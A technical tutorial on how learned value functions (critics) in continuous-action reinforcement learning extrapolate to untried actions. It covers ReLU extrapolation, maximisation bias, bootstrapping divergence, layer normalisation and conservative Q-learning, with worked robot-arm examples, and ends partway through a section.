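# Inspecting Learned Value Functions over Continuous Actions

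## What is a value function, and why is it hard to see over continuous actions?

In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the total reward an agent can expect to collect from some point onwards. Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for making decisions in sequence (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). An agent, such as a robot's control software, chooses an action, the environment responds, and over many rounds the agent learns to favour actions that bring more reward. Many rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. A value function lets the agent rate an action without waiting for the outcome.

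Engineers often want to see which actions a value function rates highly and whether its ratings can be trusted. For a game with six buttons, they can print six numbers for each state, one per button. A robot's actions are lists of real numbers, so every state has infinitely many ratings, and any picture can show only a small selection of them.

### States, actions and returns

Take a robot arm with seven joints that has to put a mug on a shelf. The *state* s describes the situation at one moment: the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the mug. The *action* a is a list of seven numbers, one torque for each joint. After each action comes a *reward* r, which the designers might set to 1 when the mug reaches the shelf and to 0 at every other step. A *policy* π is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The *return* R adds up the rewards from now to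 the end of the attempt, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, an arm that puts a mug on the shelf 50 steps from now gets a return of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If the arm needs 100 steps, the return is about 0.37.

The *Q-function*, or action-value function, is the expected return after one particular action. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, use the standard definition:

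Q(s, a) = E[ R | the agent takes a in s and follows π afterwards ]

The E stands for an average over everything that chance decides. The action a need not be one that π would choose, so Q is defined for any seven torques, including those that would throw the mug across the room. The policy π chooses every action after that, so a Q-value depends on the policy as well as the action. For example, a grip on the mug's rim might be worth 0.5 if a deft policy takes over from there and almost nothing if a clumsy one does.

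### How a critic learns

Nobody can compute Q exactly for a real arm, so engineers fit a neural network to it. This network is the *critic*. Its training rests on the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever action comes next. The data are transitions (s, a, r, s′), where s′ is the state that followed. The *temporal-difference loss*, which Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, give in much this form, is an average squared error:

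L = E[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ], with y = r + γ Q̄(s′, a′)

Here a′ is an action that π selects in s′, and Q̄ is a delayed copy of the critic. Suppose the critic's value for the current action is 0.50, the reward is 0, and the delayed copy's value for the next action is 0.60. The target y is then 0.594, so training raises the 0.50 slightly. The delay keeps the target from jumping with every update. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning was very poor in many of their tasks without the delayed copy.

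Only the reward r in the target comes from the environment. The rest is the critic's own earlier estimate, and using it this way is called *bootstrapping*. Bootstrapping passes information about a reward backwards, one step per update, from the shelf to the arm's first movement, and it passes errors back in the same way.

A critic scores actions, but something else has to choose them. With a few discrete actions, the software can evaluate each one and take the best. With real-valued actions, finding the best one is an optimisation problem at every time step, which Lillicrap and colleagues judged too slow for large networks. They trained a second network, the *actor*, to map a state directly to an action, and adjusted it by following the slope of Q uphill. Their system learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks. The amount of computation the search requires is still a problem. In *Actor-Accelerated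 Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces*, Gao, Ju and colleagues (2026) start from a method that solves an optimisation problem for each action, and they also use an actor to avoid solving it.

Following a slope leads to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues, 2025) created tasks where this matters by allowing only actions inside certain balls in the action space; any other action had no effect. Nearby actions could then have very different values. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the restriction lowered the average return of TD3, a widely used actor-critic method, from 9,985 to 2,277. The paper's own method, which has no actor and finds the maximum of Q among a set of learned reference actions, fell from 9,469 to 4,358. The restriction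 may well make the task harder for any method, and results varied a good deal between training runs, so TD3's drop is weak evidence by itself. The gap that opened between the two methods is better evidence that the shape of Q over actions affects what an agent learns to do.

### Fixed data and action chunks

The temporal-difference loss can be used on recorded actions that the policy in training did not choose. *Offline reinforcement learning* relies entirely on this, because the software learns from a fixed dataset and tries nothing new during training. The rule that chose the recorded actions is called the *behaviour policy*, and it may be a person with a joystick, an old controller or a mixture. *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Residual Generative Modeling* (2021) treats it as an unknown distribution over actions, possibly produced by several policies.

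According to the same paper, an agent that can act will try an action whose value it overestimates, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but an agent learning offline from a fixed dataset cannot. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives inaccurate value estimates as one reason standard off-policy methods can fail catastrophically on fixed data.

Robot learning has meanwhile made the actions longer. An *action chunk* is a run of consecutive actions that the robot carries out without choosing afresh in between. Li and colleagues join h actions of A numbers each into one vector of A × h numbers and train the critic on the whole vector, with the target

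y = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹ rₕ₋₁ + γʰ Q̄(sₕ, next chunk)

With chunks, a single update carries reward information back h steps. An ordinary one-action critic can match that speed by training on the sum of several recorded rewards, but this introduces a bias because the current policy might not have taken the later actions that earned those rewards. A chunk critic avoids this bias because it takes all of those actions as input. Chunks also suit human demonstrations, where one movement often makes sense only as part of a longer one. However, they make the critic even harder to inspect. With five-step chunks, a length that Li and colleagues used in one of their comparisons, an action of the seven-joint arm has 35 numbers.

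### From one torque to seven

When an action is a single number, a plot can show the learned value of every action in a given state, up to the spacing of the grid. *Zeroth-Order Supervised Policy Improvement* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2020) includes such plots for Pendulum, a small test problem in which a motor has to swing a rod upright. The state has three numbers and the action is one torque. The plots show the values that TD3's critic gave to the possible torques in different states during training, with a red line at the action the policy selected. The learned Q-functions were always non-convex, and in many states TD3 failed to find the best action.

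Sun and colleagues wanted the policy to search the whole range of actions for the highest estimated value, but this leaves open whether the peaks in the estimate correspond to good actions. They assume the estimate is accurate enough to be worth searching. That is reasonable for an agent that goes on to try the action and learn from the result. With a fixed dataset, the agent can't test the action, so a wider search may only find one whose value is overestimated by more.

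Evaluating every action on a grid also quickly becomes impractical as the action gains dimensions. With 20 values per dimension, one state takes 20 evaluations for a one-dimensional action, 400 for two dimensions and 20⁷, or 1.28 billion, for seven. Even the coarsest useful grid, with three values per joint, gives the seven-joint arm 2,187 actions, as Lillicrap and colleagues pointed out. A computer doing a million evaluations a second would finish the 1.28 billion in about 21 minutes, but the seven-dimensional table would not fit on a page, and each new state needs its own table. The five-step chunk has 35 dimensions, so it would take about 3 × 10⁴⁵ evaluations.

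Random sampling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Sun and colleagues derived a bound on the distance between the best of n random actions and the optimal one. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, this bound shrinks as n to the power −1/d, where d is the number of action dimensions. Halving it takes roughly twice as many samples in one dimension and 128 times as many in seven.

Yet their method worked with only 50 sampled actions per update, even on simulated robots with many joints. They conjectured that this was because only a few dimensions of an action matter much in such tasks, but they did not test this separately. If they are right, a two-dimensional plot along the dimensions that matter could show most of the important variation in value, while a plot along other dimensions would look flat.

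### Maps of actions, maps of states and loss surfaces

Several kinds of picture in this field look alike, with a coloured plane or a hilly surface, and their captions all mention values or critics.

| Picture | What changes across it | What stays fixed | What height or colour shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of Q over actions | The action | The state and the critic's weights | Estimated return of each action |
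| Map of Q over states | The state | The critic's weights | Estimated return from each state |
| Loss surface | The critic's weights | A batch of data and targets | Mismatch between critic and targets |

In an early study, *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) mapped the game states of deep Q-networks, which play Atari games from the screen image by choosing among a few joystick moves. For each of three games, they collected 120,000 states and recorded the activations of the network's last hidden layer. They then plotted the states using t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together on a plane, and coloured each point by its estimated value.

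In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the clusters matched the stages of a strategy of digging a tunnel up the left side and then keeping the ball above the wall. The estimates rose as the tunnel neared completion. In the map of Seaquest, a submarine game, the estimates followed the oxygen level and the number of enemies but did not rise when the submarine had picked up a diver. This was a weakness, because surfacing with six divers earns a large bonus. The agent had never collected more than two divers.

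Later tools plotted what an agent had logged. *Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020) is a dashboard that plots states, actions, action values and rewards along an episode. It also projects the agent's stored experiences onto a plane, where the user can hover over a point to read the original record. These displays help an engineer find when something went wrong. Their points are situations the agent met, whereas most points on a map of Q over continuous actions represent actions the agent never took.

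Loss surfaces are further removed, since no action appears on their axes. Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), in *Visualizing Critic Match Loss Landscapes for Interpretation of Online Reinforcement Learning*, saved the critic's weights after every training episode and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to choose two directions δ and η among them. Starting from a reference point w₀, they computed

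f(α, β) = L(w₀ + α δ + β η)

over a grid of α and β. The targets of a learning critic keep moving, so they froze the states and targets of the final episode. The surface consequently does not reproduce the loss that the critic faced during training, as they acknowledge.

The critic's loss surface was a smooth slope for a controller that learned to balance a pole on a cart, but had several peaks and valleys for one that failed to steady a spacecraft. The spacecraft critic nevertheless ended in a flatter region, with a low-loss area of 20.6 compared with 3.5 for the cart-pole critic, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading that breadth as robustness. In a follow-up, *Adapting Critic Match Loss Landscape Visualization to Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Liu, Guo and Gill applied the method to a critic that learns from stored experience and found a broad, smooth basin when training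 succeeded.

Such surfaces can help explain why training converged or broke down, but they don't show whether the critic's value for an untried action is accurate. The loss is computed only on recorded data, and it measures agreement with targets that are partly estimates themselves. A critic at a deep minimum of the loss may therefore still be badly wrong about a grip that isn't in the dataset.

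### Support and truth

A high value on a map of actions raises two separate questions. The first is whether the data support it, which depends on whether the behaviour policy took comparable actions in comparable states, so that the recorded rewards bear on the estimate. The second is whether it is true, meaning that the arm would collect that return on average if it took that action and then followed the stated policy.

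Suppose that every demonstrator lifted the mug by its handle, and that the critic gives 0.8 to a grip on the rim. No data support the 0.8, but it may be right. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the field as answering counterfactual queries, because a policy can only outperform the demonstrators if it sometimes acts differently from them. An engineer who discarded every unsupported value would also discard the values of actions that improve on the demonstrations. Even the handle grip, which may appear thousands of times in the data, can have a wrong value if its target depends on a bad estimate for a later step.

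An analyst can gauge support from the dataset alone, but checking whether the critic's estimates are accurate requires evidence from outside the critic. Lillicrap and colleagues compared their critics' estimates with the returns in test episodes and found no systematic bias in simple tasks. In harder tasks the estimates were worse, although the policies were still good. This comparison covers only actions that the trained policy took.

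*Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an artificial one-step problem because the true Q-function of a complicated task is so hard to know. The true value of every action is defined in advance by a mixture of Gaussian bumps, so an analyst can compare the learned values with the true ones across the whole range of actions. On a real arm, the true values are unknown, and estimating each one takes a series of attempts.

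## Why does a critic give high values to actions that nobody tried?

The training loss compares a critic's estimates with its targets at recorded actions only. At every other action, the estimate depends on how the network generalises. Some of the errors there grow with distance from the data, and any search for the best action tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high. The errors would do little harm if they were small and fell evenly on both sides of the truth.

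### Straight lines beyond the data

Engineers usually build critics from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. The outermost regions extend without limit, and so do their linear functions, as *Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains.

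The elbow torque of the mug-carrying arm is scaled to run from −1 to 1. Suppose the demonstrators used torques between 0.2 and 0.6, and the critic's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.7 over that range. If the estimate keeps rising at the same rate, it reaches 0.9 at the full torque of 1, which nobody tried and which might throw the mug over the shelf.

A finite number of regions guarantees only that the network becomes linear eventually. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that it happens quickly. Their theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network f in an idealised setting, where the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitesimal steps. For any direction v from the origin, and any step h > 0,

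f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β h as t grows,

where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The remaining deviation from that slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Ordinary networks of various depths and widths straightened out almost as soon as they left the training range. When Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions there, R², the share of variation that a line explains, was always above 0.99.

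Extrapolating in a straight line may be correct. In the same experiments, ReLU networks extrapolated linear functions well if the training data surrounded the origin in every direction. They failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They also did much worse on linear functions when one input never varied in the training data, or when some inputs had only one sign. Robot demonstrations can easily have such gaps. For example, if no demonstrator twisted the wrist, the data do not determine the critic's slope along the wrist torque.

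Replacing ReLUs with smoother units, such as the common GELU, doesn't necessarily help. The GELU network measured in *Exactness at Inference* diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU flattens out on one side and rises on the other.

Torque limits stop the line from rising forever, but a function that is linear in all seven torques is highest at a corner of the permitted range, where every motor applies its maximum torque in one direction or the other.

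### What one update does to other actions

All the estimates share the same weights, so training on one action changes the others too. Write x for a state–action pair (s, a), θ for the weights, η for the learning rate and δ for the target minus the current estimate. Up to a constant factor, a gradient step adds ηδ∇Q(x) to the weights, where ∇ denotes the slope with respect to θ. The estimate at another pair x′ then changes by approximately

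ηδ k(x, x′), with k(x, x′) = ∇Q(x) · ∇Q(x′).

The function k is the *neural tangent kernel*. The ratio k(x, x′) / k(x, x) gives the change at x′ as a fraction of the change at x. One would expect this ratio to fall as x′ gets farther from x, so that training on a grip at the mug's handle affects similar grips most.

In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that updating a plain two-layer ReLU network with two inputs at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed its prediction at the distant point (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as its prediction at (0.1, 0.2). In a critic of this kind, a good result with a moderate action can raise the estimated value of an extreme action more than that of the moderate one.

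Training on a narrow range of actions produces a different failure. In *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) simulated a car on a line from −5 to 5. An action a between −1 and 1 moves the car by 2a and incurs a penalty of 30a², and reaching position 0 gives a reward of 100. They divided positions and actions into 500 bins each, which let them compute the true optimal Q-function. Then they trained a network on the true values of a sample of actions. When the sample contained actions within 0.5 of the best one in each state, the network recovered the true function well. When it was trained on an "expert" dataset, which contained only actions within 0.05 of the best, the network gave nearly the same value to every action in a given state.

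The labels were correct, so neither bootstrapping nor maximisation can explain this plateau. Near the top of a smooth peak the value hardly changes, and a network trained only on actions there has no data about the slopes on either side. Extending that nearly flat slope in a straight line gives a plateau. Kim and colleagues found the same flatness in critics for a simulated double pendulum and for Hopper, a one-legged robot. With expert data the kernel was high for all actions, while with more varied data it fell with distance.

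Policies that simply took the action with the highest estimate did well or badly depending on the data. The benchmark scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to about 100 for an expert. With expert data for three simulated robots, the policies scored −4.1, 1.8 and −0.2. With mixed data from partly trained agents, they scored 52.8, 92.1 and 91.2, and beat a method that imitates recorded behaviour on all three robots. Searching the whole action range for the highest estimate worked when the data included enough poor actions for the critic to learn that they lead to poor results.

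### Maximisation selects errors

Suppose 1,000 actions are equally good, and the critic's errors on them are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the largest of the 1,000 errors averages about 3.2, so the action with the highest estimate looks about 3.2 units better than it is. With 10 actions the excess is about 1.5, and with a million about 4.9. If one of the 1,000 actions were two units better than the rest, it would have the highest estimate only about one time in eight.

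Real errors aren't independent, because an update at one action also changes the estimates for nearby actions. A thousand closely spaced points on a value map therefore amount to far fewer independent errors. The errors also vary in size, because training reduces them at recorded actions but may leave them large elsewhere. If 100 recorded actions have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 100 equally good untried actions have errors with a standard deviation of 1, the action with the highest estimated value will almost always be an untried one.

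Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) met a version of this problem in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* when measuring how far two critics disagreed in a given state. They warn that looking for the largest disagreement over all actions can become an adversarial search driven by extrapolation error, so they sampled actions from the current policy instead.

An actor also searches for high values, by following the slope of Q uphill. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of using this slope to steer a flow policy, which turns random noise into an action in small steps. Using slopes taken at out-of-distribution points produced the actions farthest from the recorded ones. These actions performed poorly, which the paper attributes to exploitation of the critic's overestimates.

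### How bootstrapping multiplies an error

So far the error affects only the choice of action. In Q-learning, the maximum also enters the training target:

y = r + γ max Q̄(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how taking the maximum over estimated values selects an optimistic error, which bootstrapping then passes on to other estimates. Actor-critic methods use the actor's choice instead of the maximum, but training pushes that choice towards the action with the highest estimated value.

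A very small example shows how much this can matter. A state always returns to itself with a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99, so its true value is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The dataset contains one action in this state. Another action, which nobody tried, would have exactly the same effect and is also worth 100. Because of the way the network generalises, however, its estimate always stands a fraction ε above the estimate Q of the recorded action. The target for the recorded action is then 1 + 0.99(1 + ε)Q, and training settles where the estimate equals its own target:

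Q = 1 / (1 − 0.99(1 + ε)).

With ε at 0.5%, the recorded action's estimate settles near 198, almost twice the true value. With 1%, it settles at 10,000. Beyond about 1.01%, the factor 0.99(1 + ε) exceeds 1 and the estimate never settles. With 2%, an estimate that starts at the correct value of 100 passes 430 after 100 complete updates and 3 million after 1,000. Using a delayed copy of the critic slows the growth but doesn't change whether the estimate settles or at what value.

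At 198, the estimate matches its target exactly and the training loss is zero. The error began at an action the data doesn't support, but it has also made the value of the recorded action wrong, however much data there is for that action.

The discount factor strongly affects how much the error inflates the estimate. With γ = 0.9, the true value is 10, and a 0.5% error raises the estimate only to about 10.5. The error is also a percentage, so it grows with the estimate. If the untried action's estimate were instead a fixed 0.5 units above the recorded one, the recorded action's estimate would converge to 149.5 with γ = 0.99.

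Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, give the general form of this accumulation. Let ζₖ(s, a) be the distance between the critic and the true optimal value after k rounds of training, and δₖ(s, a) the new error that the network makes in fitting the target in round k. Then

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max E[ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′)], with the maximum again over a′.

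If the new error δ never exceeds 0.5, the total error can't settle above 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. The example with a fixed error reaches this limit, because the untried action's estimate ends up at 150, which is 50 too high. The bound helps little in practice, because training never directly reduces δ at untried actions.

Kumar and colleagues trained a standard actor-critic method on expert data for HalfCheetah, and its value estimates became enormous while its returns were negative. Adding more data didn't solve the problem. More demonstrations from the same expert contain few new kinds of action, so they do little to correct the estimates for actions missing from the data.

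The kernel explains where a percentage error like ε can come from. Suppose that x is a recorded pair and x* is the next state together with the action that maximises Q there. Each update that moves the estimate at x towards its target also moves the target, through the estimate at x*. If

γ k(x*, x) > k(x, x),

the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation. In the example of the single state, the ratio k(x*, x) / k(x, x) is 1 + ε, which gives the same threshold of about 1.01%. For a whole dataset, they collect the kernel values in matrices and compute the largest eigenvalue of γG(X*, X) − G(X, X), where X stands for all the recorded pairs and X* for the corresponding maximising ones. A positive eigenvalue means that the estimates will diverge.

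In their experiments on standard robot benchmarks, positive eigenvalues coincided with divergence, and both appeared at high discount factors. Using only steps 450 to 500 of one run, they predicted that the estimates would become infinite at step 605, and the network failed there. Their analysis leaves out the delayed copy of the critic and any constraint on the policy. It also assumes that the maximising action eventually stops changing, which it did in their runs, always at the border of the action range.

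A similar loop can arise with a few discrete actions. In the Atari game *Alien*, which has 18 actions, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) traces the loop to rewards. A reward raises an action's estimated value in one state and, through generalisation, in the next state too. The maximum then tends to select that action again, which raises the target further.

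Action chunks weaken the multiplication. A critic for five-step chunks bootstraps only once every five steps, so it multiplies the next estimate by 0.99⁵, or about 0.951. In the single-state example, an error of 0.5% then leads to an estimate of 111 instead of 198, and the estimate diverges only if the error is above about 5.2%. Chunking helps only if the errors themselves don't grow, but they may well grow, because a chunk of 35 numbers leaves far more room for untried actions than a single action of seven.

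### Inside and outside the convex hull

Extrapolation is most obviously a problem beyond the outer edge of the data. Researchers often describe this edge using the *convex hull*, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the data points. In general, it is the set of all weighted averages of the data points, with nonnegative weights that add up to one.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), which introduced the PARS training method, divides OOD actions into those inside the hull and those outside it. Inside the hull, the critic interpolates between recorded actions. Outside it, values that were rising at the edge can keep rising because there is no data to limit them.

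In *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022) had already found such a difference in a simple task. An agent moves along a line from −10 to 10 in steps of at most 1, and receives more reward the closer it gets to the right-hand end. They removed different parts of the data and compared the learned values with the true ones. The errors tended to be low inside the hull and just beyond it.

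They also proved a bound. Let x be any state–action pair, x₀ the nearest pair in the dataset and d the distance between them. Then

|Q(x) − Q(x₀)| ≤ C₁ ( √min(‖x‖, ‖x₀‖) · √d + 2d ),

where ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x and C₁ is a constant that depends on the learned weights. If C₁ and the smaller of the two lengths are both 1, the estimate can change by at most 0.28 over a distance of 0.04, and by at most 0.12 over a distance of 0.01. Inside the hull, d can't exceed the distance B between the two data points that lie farthest apart. Outside the hull it has no such limit.

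The proof assumes an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, an infinitesimal learning rate, and targets that stay stable while the critic fits them. With ordinary networks on three simulated robots, the largest observed changes in Q increased with distance from the data, and they were smaller for most points inside the hull than outside.

The theorem limits how much the estimate changes between x₀ and x, but it does not limit the error at x₀. If bootstrapping has raised the estimate for a recorded action from 100 to 198, nearby actions will have estimates near 198 too. The true value may also change abruptly over a short distance, for example when a slightly wider grip misses the handle. Since C₁ grows in proportion to the targets, the bound loosens as the estimates inflate.

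The theorem uses the same formula inside and outside the hull, so an action just outside the hull but close to a recorded one has a tighter bound than an action in a large gap in the middle. Actions in such a gap can be dangerous. If half of the demonstrators carried the mug to the left of a lamp and half to the right, the average of their actions lies inside the hull but drives the mug into the lamp.

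Li, Zhan and colleagues draw the hull around state–action pairs, whereas the PARS paper mostly draws it around the actions recorded in a single state. A robot with continuous joint angles hardly ever visits exactly the same state twice, so the single-state hull is usually just one point unless the analyst pools similar states.

The convex hull is even less useful for long action chunks. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a result for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the convex hull of the earlier points only if there are more than about 2^(d/2) / d of them. This formula is exact only in the limit of large d, but it gives roughly 5,300 points for a five-step chunk of 35 numbers and 490 million for a ten-step chunk of 70 numbers.

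The same pattern appeared in real data. When three image collections were randomly projected to 10 dimensions, between 81% and 89% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 30 dimensions, between 0% and 22% did. The test images were of the same kind as the training images, so being outside the hull didn't make them unusual. Smooth chunks may fall inside the hull more often than these figures suggest. The chance of falling inside depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, and the 35 numbers of a smooth movement may vary along far fewer than 35 independent directions.

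### Layer normalisation and the edge of the action range

*Layer normalisation* is a common remedy for runaway estimates. It subtracts the mean from a layer's outputs, divides them by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. The normalised outputs have the same overall size however large the input is. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023) uses this to show that if the last hidden layer is normalised, no estimate can exceed the length of the final weight vector, up to a constant that depends on the layer's width. This limit holds for untried actions as well as recorded ones.

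In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved a more general result for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. Layer normalisation at any single layer keeps the network's expected output within a fixed bound for every input. Without it, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. They also trained small finite networks on one-dimensional curves. Beyond the edge of the data, the outputs of networks without layer normalisation continued the trend, while the outputs of those with it soon levelled off.

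The guarantee depends on the training process as well as the architecture. Ziomek and colleagues show that, with some settings of its weights, a network with layer normalisation can fit the data perfectly and still give unbounded outputs. The proven bound may also be very loose.

Layer normalisation also makes the kernel more local. In the two-input network of Yue and colleagues, it made an update's effect peak at the updated point and fall with distance. Layer normalisation prevented divergence in their offline experiments and helped most when data were scarce. With 1% of the usual data, it raised the combined score over nine tasks from 70 to 228 for TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that also imitates the data. It made little difference with the full datasets.

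A bounded estimate can still be too high, however. The PARS paper compared recorded actions with the actions that maximised the critic's estimate. Its measure was the length of the action vector as a fraction of the greatest possible length, averaged over five training runs:

| Actions | Hopper (medium) | Pen (cloned) | AntMaze (umaze, diverse) | AntMaze (ultra, diverse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the dataset | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
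| Maximising, no layer normalisation | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Maximising, with layer normalisation | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

When each component of an action can range from −1 to 1, only the corners have the maximum length. A length of 0.98 or 0.99 of that maximum therefore means that nearly every component is close to a limit. Layer normalisation hardly changed this. It can flatten a rising slope, but even a slight upward tilt is enough to put the highest point at the edge.

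These critics bootstrapped from the recorded next action, so their training never involved a maximum over actions. The maxima moved to the edge of the action space because of how the networks generalised, not because of inflated targets.

The lengths show where the highest estimates lie, but not whether they are false. Full power is sometimes the best choice, for instance when a motor has to reach a position as fast as possible. However, the maximum lies at the edge for almost every state in four datasets, which suggests that the network causes this rather than the tasks, especially as Yue and colleagues saw the same drift during divergence.

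The sign of the rewards matters too. A new network's outputs are close to zero, and if updates have only local effects, estimates far from the data stay near zero. Those estimates are low when the recorded returns are positive, but in a task with a reward of −1 per step, all true values are negative and zero would be the highest value on the map. The PARS paper says its method works best with positive values and suggests shifting the rewards when the values are not positive.

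### A toy regression with a rising target

The clearest pictures of layer normalisation come from a regression problem that Ball and colleagues devised and the PARS paper adapted. The two inputs x₁ and x₂ stand for an action, and the function to learn is

y = c √(x₁² + x₂²).

The training data lie within a circle of radius 0.5 around the origin, while the permitted actions fill the square from −1 to 1 in both directions. In the PARS version, a plain three-layer ReLU network gave very high predictions outside the circle. Layer normalisation lowered them, but they stayed higher than the predictions inside the circle. The constant c sets the scale of the rewards, and raising it from 1 to 100 together with layer normalisation noticeably lowered the predictions outside the circle.

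The function as printed is a cone that rises in every direction from the origin. It equals 0.5c at the edge of the data and about 1.41c at the corners of the square, so the correct values outside the data are higher than any inside it. The cone is linear along every ray from the origin, and a ReLU network can extrapolate that kind of function correctly. Both papers describe the plain network's high predictions as overestimation, but the network overestimates only where its prediction exceeds the cone.

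The experiment shows that layer normalisation and larger rewards lower the estimates outside the data, but not that the lower estimates are more accurate. For the printed function with c = 100, a prediction of 50 at a corner is about 91 too low. The PARS paper proposes keeping these estimates below the highest value in the data because a network can't learn the true trend outside the data. It also adds a penalty on physically impossible actions to push the estimates down further. This is a sensible precaution for an agent that can't test its actions.

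## How does the training method shape values outside the data?

Layer normalisation and larger rewards lower a critic's values outside the data indirectly, through the way the network generalises. Many training methods for fixed datasets act on those values directly, with a loss that lowers the estimates for untried actions or ties them to the estimates for recorded ones. On a value map of such a critic, a ring of low values around the recorded actions may come from the loss alone, even if the untried actions are excellent. Other methods leave the values of untried actions entirely to the network's extrapolation. Two critics trained on the same mug demonstrations can therefore give the same untried grip values of 0.1 and 0.9, so an analyst has to know how each was trained before interpreting the colours.

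### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which newer methods still use as a baseline. It adds a term to the temporal-difference loss:

α ( E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_data[Q(s, a)] ) + ½ E_data[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

Here E_π is an average over actions that the current policy π chooses, and E_data is an average over recorded actions. Minimising the loss lowers the values of the policy's actions and raises the values of the recorded ones, and α sets the strength of both effects. If the policy chooses actions exactly as the demonstrators did, the two effects cancel.

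In a critic that stored a separate number for every action, setting the derivative of this loss to zero would give

Q(s, a) = y − α ( π(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1 ),

where π_β is the behaviour policy. Take α = 0.1 and two grips that both have a target of 0.5. The demonstrators used the first grip half of the time and the policy uses it a quarter of the time, so its value becomes 0.55. The demonstrators used the second grip 5% of the time and the policy uses it 25% of the time, so its value becomes 0.1. The grips are equally good, and the whole difference of 0.45 comes from how often people and policy chose them.

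For an action that is absent from the data, π_β is zero, and the action's learned value would fall without limit. In a neural network, that value depends on weights shared with recorded actions, which limits the fall. How far it falls depends on the network, on α and on how often the policy chose the action during training. For continuous actions, the software also adjusts α automatically during training, so the analyst can't read the strength of the downward push from a settings file.

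The version that Kumar and colleagues mostly used replaces the average over the policy's actions with log Σ exp Q(s, a), a soft maximum over all actions. It pushes estimates down hardest where they are highest. With real-valued actions, the software has to estimate the sum from a sample of actions, and they found this estimate noisy when actions have many dimensions. When each action is a chunk of 35 numbers, the sample might well miss a narrow false peak and leave it in place.

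With a large enough α, CQL guarantees that the critic's average value over the policy's actions is no higher than the policy's true value. The guarantee doesn't cover single actions, and recorded actions can come out too high. Without the term that raises recorded actions, the bound holds for every action that the behaviour policy might take, but the estimates become much lower. Kumar and colleagues measured this on three Hopper datasets by subtracting the policy's actual return from the value that the critic predicted:

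| Hopper dataset | CQL | CQL without the raising term | Lowest of 20 ordinary critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43.2 | −151.4 | 24,050 |
| Mixed | −10.9 | −22.9 | 2,470 |
| Medium | −7.5 | −156.7 | 885,000 |

CQL's value estimates were far closer to the true returns than those of ordinary critics, and they were too low rather than too high. These estimates are averages over a policy's actions, however, so they don't show where on a map the values are too low. The paper also proves that, with a large enough α, the penalty makes the gap in value between recorded actions and the actions it pushes down larger than it would be after the same update without the penalty. A CQL map should therefore show bright recorded actions in dark surroundings, with more contrast than the true returns would give.

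### What an equal penalty hides

Suppose the demonstrators always gripped the mug by its handle, which has a true return of 0.6. Gripping the rim would return 0.8 and gripping the base 0.1, but nobody tried either. An ordinary critic estimates 0.7 for both untried grips, and a penalty then lowers each estimate by 0.5.

| Grip | True return | Estimate without penalty | Estimate with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
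| Handle (recorded) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rim (untried) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Base (untried) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

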